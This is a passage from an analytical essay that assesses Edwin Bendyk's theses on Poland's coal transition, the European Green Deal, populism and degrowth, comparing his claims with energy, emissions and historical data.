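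### Coal after 1989

Bendyk thinks democratic Poland continued to delay. In the theses Ruszkowski printed, he accuses PiS and the governments before it of opportunism, a lack of strategic ability and disrespect for facts, and says they have left the country almost no room for manoeuvre. He writes that many politicians have a "coal syndrome", the belief that coal guarantees Poland's energy security.

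His main example is President Andrzej Duda, who told miners around the time of the Katowice climate summit that Polish coal would last another 200 years. (The theses put the summit in 2019, but it took place in December 2018.) The claim was geologically plausible. *Poland*, by the European coal industry association EURACOAL, gives hard coal reserves of 22.3 billion tonnes, enough for more than 300 years at the rate Poland was then mining. But Bendyk's argument is about what it takes to get the coal out, and here he has a good case. Steinhoff and Karbownik (2025), in *Konieczność restrukturyzacji górnictwa węgla kamiennego jako warunek bezpieczeństwa energetycznego państwa*, report that annual output per mine worker fell from 736 tonnes in 2017 to 555 in 2023. The industry lost 13.7 billion złoty in 2024. Steinhoff, a former economy minister, and Karbownik, a mining professor, consider restructuring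 the mines necessary for the country's energy security.

The charge that governments had no strategy is only partly fair. Poland had 70 coal mines with about 416,000 workers in 1990 and 19 with 71,800 in August 2025, according to Polityka Insight, a Warsaw research firm. Closing most of an industry in a democracy took some political ability, especially as miners had strong unions and influential politicians on their side. But power stations moved away from coal much more slowly than the mines closed, and in 2018 coal still supplied 78.3% of Polish electricity.

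In September 2020 the government agreed with the unions to end coal mining by 2049. According to EURACOAL, the energy policy adopted a few months later expected coal to supply 56% of electricity in 2030. Coal's share had already fallen to a little over half by 2024. Polityka Insight expects only 6 to 7 gigawatts of coal plants to remain in 2030, burning 5 to 6 million tonnes a year, because renewables and gas are replacing them. Coal power has declined faster than the government planned, so Bendyk was right that the official plans were unrealistic but wrong to suggest that Poland had almost no way out.

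### Poland and the Green Deal

Bendyk writes that Polish politicians at Katowice praised coal but also pursued a cleverer strategy, presenting Poland's dependence on it as the result of historical disadvantage and arguing that other countries should help pay for the move away from coal. He traces the European Union's Just Transition Fund, which supports coal regions, to this effort.

A year later the Union turned to the European Green Deal, its plan to reach climate neutrality by 2050. The plan included cutting emissions by 50 to 55% by 2030, investing about a trillion euros over ten years and providing 100 billion for a just transition. At the summit of 12 December 2019 Poland refused to commit to the 2050 target, this time without its usual Central European allies. Bendyk says this left Poland outside the programme until it worked out a plan of its own. That overstates it, since EU climate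 rules and carbon prices still applied to Poland, but in July 2020 EU leaders decided that a country that had not made the commitment could draw only half of its share of the Just Transition Fund.

Bendyk writes that the Green Deal has precise goals but is less a detailed plan than a search for a baseline that Europe can use whether it chooses green modernization or controlled degrowth. He thinks Europe also has to rebuild its political and social system, roughly as it did in the seventeenth century. He doesn't explain in the theses what this would involve, so it is hard to say what Poland should have done differently in 2019 apart from signing.

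### Ubu in the West

Bendyk also uses Poland to make a political argument. Jarry's Ubu is a greedy coward who murders the king of Poland and takes his throne. In passages that Sawczuk quotes, Bendyk calls Ubu a perfect model for the tyrants that Europe's eastern borderlands produced in the twentieth century. He says the character also fed a stereotype that let Westerners who didn't understand the region's politics attribute them to the natural absurdity of the place. Then Ubu-like figures appeared in France, Britain and the United States. Bendyk concludes that some of the causes exist everywhere, and that defeating an Ubu achieves little if those causes remain. He therefore thinks that removing PiS would not be enough.

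Bendyk also argues that the state under PiS went wrong by trying to radically reduce the growing complexity it faced, and so escaped into "a sphere of myths and fantasy". He compares this to pataphysics, Jarry's mock science of imaginary solutions. Duda's claim that Poland has 200 years of coal is an obvious example.

The theory is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. If rising complexity drives civilization towards a physical barrier, a government that reduces complexity might seem to be doing the right thing. Bendyk could answer that PiS simplified its account of the world and left the power stations, debts and supply chains as complicated as before. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that "complexity" refers both to a material burden that society may have to reduce and to a set of facts that a government has to face.

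Sawczuk thinks the Ubu argument is useful because it undermines two myths. Polish nationalists like to believe their country's history is unique. After 1989, Polish liberals believed Poland had to catch up with an idealized West by copying its institutions, and many people in the West judged Poland by how well it copied them. Sawczuk thinks this attitude helped provoke the nationalist backlash. If the West can produce its own Ubus and needs a Great Transformation just to survive, it can't be the end point of Poland's development.

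He also warns against explaining populism entirely by large causes. Donald Trump might have lost in 2016 without the electoral college, and Brexit might not have happened without a badly managed quarrel inside the Conservative Party. PiS won its majority in 2015 with less than 38% of the vote because a left-wing coalition got 7.6%, short of the 8% it needed to enter parliament. This is a strong objection to reading every populist victory as a sign of civilizational crisis. It explains less about why PiS was close enough to a majority for luck to matter, and Bendyk's search for deeper causes still makes sense for that question.

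Polish elections since 2023 offer some support for each of them. PiS came first again in October 2023, with about 35%, but lost its majority, and a coalition under Donald Tusk replaced it. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidency with 50.9%. As Bendyk had predicted, losing office didn't end the party's appeal. But the margins were small enough that candidates, campaigns or chance could have decided the results, and the results don't show that the party's appeal is connected to physical limits.

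### The New Climatic Regime

Bendyk takes his most disturbing political idea from Latour. In the theses, the New Climatic Regime is an order in which the global elites who control capital know that climate change is real and that one Earth is not enough for everybody. On this view, they therefore cut the ties of solidarity and deregulated the economy so that the richest 1% could go on accumulating wealth, and half-hearted climate policy is a facade.

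This is weak as history. Latour himself offered it as a hypothesis, and the theses present no evidence that elites reasoned this way. The dates are also a problem, because Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan began deregulating around 1980, while climate change became a major political issue only at the end of that decade. A more modest version doesn't need a shared intention. Rich people and rich countries can protect themselves from climate damage more easily than others, and if they do so separately, solidarity may weaken without anyone planning it.

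Bendyk fears that the Green Deal could become Europe's version of this regime. He argues that forcing emissions down as fast as possible within the present economic model will provoke a political reaction, in which people form "neotribal" groups around shrinking resources and defend them with violence. A political reaction is plausible. In 2018 a planned rise in French fuel taxes set off the yellow vest protests, and the government dropped the increase. But tribal violence would be a much more extreme reaction than a tax protest, and governments can return the money to households or change the timing. Bendyk's prediction also mixes two possible causes of conflict, climate policy and scarcity itself. Slower emissions cuts could ease conflict over climate policy but, by allowing more warming, worsen conflict over scarcity.

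Bendyk (2020) goes further in *Mimetyczna pokusa apokalipsy*, an essay on the French thinker René Girard, who believed that people imitate each other's desires and that the resulting rivalry escalates into violence. Bendyk agrees with Girard that the political response to an ecological crisis would be deadlier than floods or heat. He points to the killers in Christchurch and El Paso, who called themselves ecofascists, and to right-wing parties in Europe that have taken up environmental themes. As proof he cites Syria, where he says climate change was the main factor behind the violence of the civil war.

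He cites no research for this. The best-known study supporting it, by Colin Kelley and colleagues in 2015, estimated that human influence had made a drought as severe as Syria's in 2007–2010 two to three times more likely. They argued that crop failures drove farming families into the cities and added to unrest there. They described the drought as a contributing factor, but not as the main one. In 2017 Jan Selby and three co-authors examined each step of that argument. They found no clear and reliable evidence that climate change had contributed to the drought, far less migration than others had claimed, and no solid evidence that this migration helped to start the war.

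One can accept Kelley's account of the drought and still reject Bendyk's sentence. Neighbouring countries also had dry years but no civil war, and in Syria the government shot at protesters demanding political change. By Bendyk's reasoning, the political response is what kills, so he should have looked first to the Assad regime. The Syria claim comes from the essay, and the book's argument does not depend on it.

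### Centre and periphery

The last of the theses is more hopeful. Bendyk writes that the world is in an interregnum, with the old order failing and no new one in place, and that the differences between centre and periphery are shrinking as both face a common challenge. The centre still has more capital, knowledge and experience in managing complexity, but the two are equally helpless, or equally strong, at creating new stories about the world. He adds the condition that peripheral countries must not marginalize themselves or give up a "universal code" on the advice of false realists.

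The theses leave out a good Polish example. In 1980 shipyard workers and intellectuals in Poland, then a poor, indebted communist state, set up an independent union whose membership Nuti put at ten million. Few people in Paris or Washington had imagined such a thing. But new ideas also need publishers, universities and translators, and the centre has more of those. Bendyk's own sources show how uneven the exchange is. He takes the Seneca cliff and involuntary degrowth from Italians, the New Climatic Regime from a Frenchman and the energy trap from a Spanish university. Poland mostly supplies the case material, and the energy part of it is the least secure.

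## What technology can do in the book's possible futures

In the theses that Ruszkowski printed, Bendyk writes that only a new "Promethean technology" could stop the systemic decomposition he sees in rich economies. He means an advance in obtaining energy comparable to coal and later to oil and gas. He adds that neither nuclear power nor renewables, as they stood in 2020, offered such a leap.

The term comes from Bonaiuti, who took it from the Romanian-American economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. Georgescu-Roegen counted only two Promethean technologies before our time, fire and the heat engine. Both set off a chain reaction. A spark can burn a forest, and a steam engine burning a little coal can drain a mine that yields much more coal, and metal for more engines. If a technology could not reproduce itself this way, he called it feasible but not viable. Around 1980 he put solar collectors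 in that class, because the energy to make them came from other fuels.

### Solar, wind and batteries since 2020

Renewable electricity has become much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity in 2024 at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour from new large solar plants, about 90% below the 2010 level, and 3.4 cents from onshore wind. Batteries, which partly compensate for unreliable sun and wind, have also become cheaper. The research firm BloombergNEF found that battery packs for stationary storage cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 45% less than a year earlier. According to the think tank Ember, solar and wind output grew by more than world electricity demand in the first half of 2025, and renewables generated more electricity than coal.

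A low price does not prove a high EROEI, since a panel factory can run on cheap coal power. But if a solar plant has an EROEI of 10 and lasts 25 years, it returns the energy spent on it in two and a half years and supplies surplus energy for more than twenty. Solar power can therefore pass Georgescu-Roegen's test in principle, but it hasn't yet done so because the mines, smelters and ships used to make and transport the panels still run largely on fossil fuels.

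It is more doubtful that this amounts to a leap like coal. Coal gave people far more energy than they had ever had, while renewables are mostly needed to replace fuels that people already burn, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use. But Bendyk's condition is stricter than his problem requires. To avoid decline, a society has to maintain an adequate energy surplus. It needs a dramatic increase only if its complexity must keep growing, which is the assumption Bendyk wants readers to question.

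The historical theory behind the condition is also unsettled. The highlights of Bonaiuti's paper, as reproduced by P2P Foundation, treat Promethean technologies as the cause of economic expansion. Menegat (2024), who also builds on Georgescu-Roegen, agrees that declining returns to complexity limit innovation, but argues that nobody can clearly establish whether innovations cause social and economic change or result from it. If that is right, waiting for the next Promethean technology is a poor strategy, because the institutions that would make it transformative might have to come first. Mainstream growth theory does not settle the question, and Naudé calls its failure to deal properly with energy in innovation "a glaring gap".

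### Green modernization and controlled degrowth

Bendyk sees no Promethean technology coming, so he thinks the realistic aim is to turn involuntary degrowth into controlled degrowth rather than to keep the economy growing through green modernization.

Green modernization and controlled degrowth need roughly the same machines, but in very different quantities. If energy demand keeps growing by 1.3% a year, as it did in the decade to 2023, it will be 38% higher after 25 years. If it shrinks by 1% a year, it will be 22% lower. The growing economy would then need almost 80% more energy than the shrinking one, and correspondingly more mines, grids and storage. Green modernization therefore relies on engineers and factories to keep ahead of demand. Controlled degrowth relies on them less, but it requires institutions that can pay pensions, service debts and keep the peace while output falls. No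 rich democracy has deliberately been run this way.

Degrowth's supporters think green modernization requires something impossible. In *Degrowth* (2021), the ecological economist Federico Demaria argues that energy cannot be recycled, that the world economy recycles less than 10% of its materials, and that technology is no "magic bullet". He also writes that about half of all processed materials are used for energy and are basically fossil fuels. That figure partly weakens his argument, because an economy that runs on sun and wind still needs copper and steel but doesn't burn them. Replacing fossil fuels would therefore remove much of the material flow that can never be recycled.

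Anyone who plans to shrink an economy through degrowth while replacing its energy system should explain how they would protect research and construction from the cuts. Naudé sees innovation declining in stagnant Western economies, though this doesn't show that smaller economies must innovate less.

Money matters on both paths. In a slide from his 2021 talk, Bendyk says that a dollar of American public debt went with $2.41 of growth in the 1950s, 41 cents in 1970 and 3 cents in 2014. If borrowing really did so little for growth, it would be a poor way to finance a new energy system. But governments borrow most when the economy is weak, so a low ratio can mean that a recession caused the debt. The ratio is also a poor guide to what a dollar spent on a wind farm would earn.

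People who agree on replacing fossil fuels still disagree about what should replace them. In the theses, Bendyk uses the dispute between supporters of fully renewable energy and supporters of renewables plus nuclear power to illustrate how entangled the problem is. The first camp believes that renewables could cover all the world's energy needs by 2050, including heat and transport. Bendyk (2024) develops the political side of the dispute in a later essay, *Czarna przyszłość zielonej transformacji*, where he writes that nuclear energy concentrates capital and the power needed to control such complex infrastructure, while renewables make a dispersed and more democratic system possible. Renewables don't guarantee such a system, since a few large companies can own wind farms too, and most solar manufacturing is already in China.

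Bendyk concludes that politics will decide the outcome, and that voters need to know more than they do. He cites a survey by the AGH University in Kraków in which 61% of people who knew how a geothermal plant works would accept one nearby, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Knowledge may well increase acceptance, though people who already like such projects are also more likely to have read about them.

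The 2024 essay sounds much closer to green modernization than the book does. In it, Bendyk argues that replacing imported fuels would protect the climate, make Europe more secure and make its economy more competitive. In the theses, he had warned of a backlash against forcing down emissions within the present economic model. The essay introduces a collection on public opinion, so the absence of degrowth does not mean he had retracted the idea. Still, someone who read only this essay would not guess that Bendyk thought growth had reached an absolute physical barrier.

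### Burning fossil fuels to replace them

The most contested claim in the theses concerns fossil fuels. Bendyk writes that extracting more of them to preserve the present economic model is "a crime and a stupidity", because nobody can preserve it. But he argues that it is necessary to use them to the maximum to carry out the Great Transformation, and that people who oppose both uses lack imagination.

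He thinks lasting climate protection depends on rebuilding the energy system and the economy, so the priority should be to do that quickly and effectively. If protecting the climate were the only priority, the world should stop extracting fossil fuels as soon as possible. But rebuilding takes a lot of energy, and fossil fuels are the dense, high-EROEI source available now. Sawczuk adds that the work has to start before extraction becomes too costly, a deadline Bendyk draws from the PRL.

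The first steel towers and silicon wafers do have to be made with the existing energy system, but "to the maximum" does not follow. By a rough calculation, a plant with an EROEI of 10 and a lifetime of 25 years takes two and a half years of its own output to build. Building a complete replacement system over 25 years would therefore take about a tenth of the finished system's annual output each year, or a fifth with an EROEI of 5. Most fossil fuel would still go to ordinary driving, heating and manufacturing, the use that Bendyk calls a crime.

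The obvious objection is the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. A tonne from a wind turbine factory warms the planet as much as a tonne from a sports car. The Global Carbon Project estimated that, at the start of 2026, the remaining budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C was about 170 billion tonnes, or roughly four years of emissions at the current rate. For 2°C it was about 1,050 billion tonnes.

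Fossil fuels emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If they supplied all the construction energy in the example above, and the new system delivered as much energy as they do now, building it would emit about 95 billion tonnes over 25 years. That is more than half of the budget for 1.5°C but only a tenth of the budget for 2°C. The real amount could be lower, because finished solar and wind plants can power the construction of later ones, or higher, because making cement releases carbon dioxide whatever the fuel. If today's fossil fuel use also continued unchanged for those 25 years, it would emit another 950 billion tonnes, and the two together would use up almost the whole 2°C budget.

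Bendyk's theses distinguish between uses of fuel by their purpose, so he could reply that he wants to redirect fuel that people will burn anyway, and that he has already condemned the burning that uses up most of the budget. This position is reasonable, but it requires a rule for telling the two uses apart and a limit on the total. The theses include neither, so any oil company could describe its next field as a bridge to something cleaner.

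The philosopher Ewa Bińczyk describes how that happens, though she isn't writing about Bendyk. In the interview *Nadzieja na gruzach racjonalności* (Bińczyk and Rogala, 2025), she attacks the "overshoot" thinking that she believes took hold after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On this view, the world can go on profiting from fossil fuels and clean up in three or four decades with technologies that remove carbon from the air. She compares it to a cancer patient who postpones treatment for 40 or 50 years in the hope of better medicine. The comparison doesn't fit Bendyk's own plan, because he wants to start building immediately, but it does fit the likely result if governments use his argument to keep burning fossil fuels without pursuing the purpose he had in mind.

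Bińczyk also disagrees with Bendyk about what stands in the way of decarbonization. She thinks that full decarbonization is already technically feasible, and that the owners of wells, pipelines and refineries resist it because it would make their assets worthless. This counts against Bendyk's suggestion that today's opponent may become the best ally. Oil companies have capital and engineers that a transition could use, but they earn more from a slow one. An alliance with them would probably require the kind of pressure that Bendyk dismisses as unimaginative.

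### Microprocessors and the "programmed world"

Bendyk's account of digital technology comes from the 2021 talk. Only a set of brief slides survives from that talk, so any fuller explanation is partly interpretation.

Bendyk used the chip shortage of that time to illustrate the limits of complexity. On his slides, he calls microprocessors the most complex technical objects and a strategic resource of the twenty-first century. He says their development is approaching physical limits, three companies (Intel, Samsung and TSMC) control production, and one company, ASML, makes the machines they use. His account of the industry is too broad for chips in general, which many companies make, but it was fair for the most advanced ones. The Dutch firm ASML was the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their smallest features.

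The example supports a modest version of his argument. When so much depends on a few factories, a drought, a fire or a war in one place can stop car plants on another continent. But the shortage eased within about two years, as manufacturers added capacity and demand cooled. A system can be fragile without being close to collapse, and in this case higher prices and new investment did much to end the shortage. A blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, would test the system far more severely, though its cause would be political rather than thermodynamic.

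Bendyk expects the digital revolution and the ecological transition to converge, as they do when software balances a grid full of solar panels and car batteries. In his account, infrastructure then becomes even more complex, technical and social systems merge, and people enter a "programmed world". The state, which he describes with Max Weber's image of an iron cage of rationality, loses legitimacy to the new system's "algorithmic hyperrationality".

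Weber was describing bureaucracy, whose officials apply general rules to everyone. Bendyk presumably means that when software sets prices, routes traffic and ranks news for each person, second by second, an office with forms and deadlines looks slow and arbitrary. This plausibly describes how people come to feel about public services. The slides contain no evidence that it lowers trust in the state, and states can use the same software.

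The idea is also hard to reconcile with *W stronę Eko-Rzeczpospolitej* (Bendyk, 2021), an essay on the green transition and democracy that he wrote four months later. There he argues that expert knowledge does not by itself make decisions legitimate. Even mass vaccination, which is simple compared with rebuilding an economy, met widespread resistance. If people don't obey experts just because the experts are right, they have no obvious reason to defer to an algorithm because it is more rational than an official. The two claims are compatible only if algorithms can weaken the state's authority without gaining any of their own, which would leave nobody able to get people to accept a hard decision.

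In the talk, Bendyk focuses on energy, raw materials, governance, geopolitics and who has the authority to decide. The sources found contain no argument about superintelligent AI or misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

### The "Seneca strategy"

Bendyk writes that to follow the Seneca strategy, societies should recognize the system's dynamics, enter into "resonance" with them and help shape the change. The term comes from physics, where small, well-timed pushes can move a heavy swing.

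A few months before the seminar on Bendyk's book, Michael Kranhold, a director at the German grid company 50Hertz, described a similar case to the same seminar series. Eastern Germany cut back its lignite industry between 1990 and 2001. More than 16,000 workers lost their jobs, and some companies dismissed their entire staff, but the companies agreed a social plan with the unions and offered retraining. According to Ruszkowski, participants found the lessons useful but warned against copying them automatically, because Germany's economy in the 1990s differed from Poland's today. The rich western half of the country also helped pay for the change in eastern Germany.

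Bendyk's strategy of working with the direction of change is easy to apply to closing a lignite mine, because everyone can see which way the industry is heading. It is less helpful when the direction is in dispute. Governments that subsidized diesel cars to cut emissions thought they were working with the direction of change. Going along with change doesn't guarantee a decent result either, so the strategy needs an aim as well as a sense of timing. The elites in Latour's New Climatic Regime also recognize what is happening, and they adapt to it by abandoning everyone else.

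In his July 2021 essay, Bendyk proposes a way to choose among these futures. Countries can become climate-neutral with different technologies, forms of organization and social policies, and each choice favours different interests. He therefore says that Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist who tells politicians to listen to the scientists, is both right and mistaken. Scientists can establish that emissions must fall, but they can't decide who should pay. He wants an "Eco-Republic" in which green conservatives, eco-socialists and believers in technological progress accept that the threat is real and argue about the response. In the talk, he uses France as an example. After the yellow vest protests, the government held a national debate and a citizens' panel before passing a climate law. This procedure was better, although many panel members thought the law fell well short of what they had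 proposed.

### Enlightened catastrophism

In his 2020 essay on René Girard, Bendyk asks what might motivate people to act in time. Girard thought only religion and culture could restrain the violence that imitation sets off. Bendyk offers nuclear deterrence as a counterexample. Each superpower refrained from attacking because it was certain the other would strike back, so calculation rather than faith has kept the world from nuclear war so far.

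Deterrence is a poor model for climate policy because no one retaliates against a country that burns coal, and the harm falls mostly on others. Bendyk turns instead to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who recommended a "heuristic of fear": if a technology might have catastrophic and irreversible effects, people should hold back from using it. Bendyk objects that this tells people when to refrain, while climate policy requires them to build. Fear can also move people to act, but he thinks right-wing populists are the experts at using it politically, and that ecofascists could follow them.

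Bendyk finds a way out in the "enlightened catastrophism" of the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. As he reads Dupuy, the probability of disaster justifies restraint, and the probability of good outcomes should likewise motivate action. He argues that the world will not end in 2030, though it will be harder to save by then, and that the "business as usual" scenarios activists quote are reference points for analysts, not forecasts. In his 2017 essay *End of the world, or a New Hope*, he had likewise insisted that apocalypse was only one of several scenarios in the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*.

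Bendyk's version of Dupuy's idea is gentler than the one in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. Dupuy thought people know that a catastrophe is likely but still don't believe it, and that talking about probabilities makes it easier for them not to. He wanted them to treat the catastrophe as their fixed future, so that they would do what it takes to prevent it. Bendyk keeps Dupuy's name for the idea but mostly emphasizes hope.

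The essay also describes technology differently from the theses. Bendyk writes that innovation is unpredictable, that nobody should count on a miracle technology, and that many incremental changes in technology, social life and awareness can add up to change the whole system. No one, he says, can predict how a complex system will develop. He warns that demanding fast action because everyone supposedly knows what to do is the surest way to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the theses, by contrast, the crisis is unavoidable and only a breakthrough on the scale of coal could prevent decomposition.

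Bendyk may have changed his mind. The essay doesn't mention Covid-19, so he probably wrote it before the pandemic, which the theses treat as a symptom of the crisis. His distinction between crisis and catastrophe removes some of the conflict, since a crisis can be certain while its outcome stays open. But if complex systems are unpredictable, that weakens confident forecasts of a crisis as much as forecasts of an apocalypse. Dupuy's method of treating a crisis as certain in order to avoid it could have defended the book's certainty, but Bendyk can't use it because he derives that certainty from thermodynamics.

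Events since 2020 have supported the essay's view of technology. Solar manufacturers made thinner wafers, better cells and bigger factories, and the price of panels fell by roughly a fifth or more each time cumulative production doubled. No single one of these steps was comparable to the steam engine or would have qualified as Promethean.
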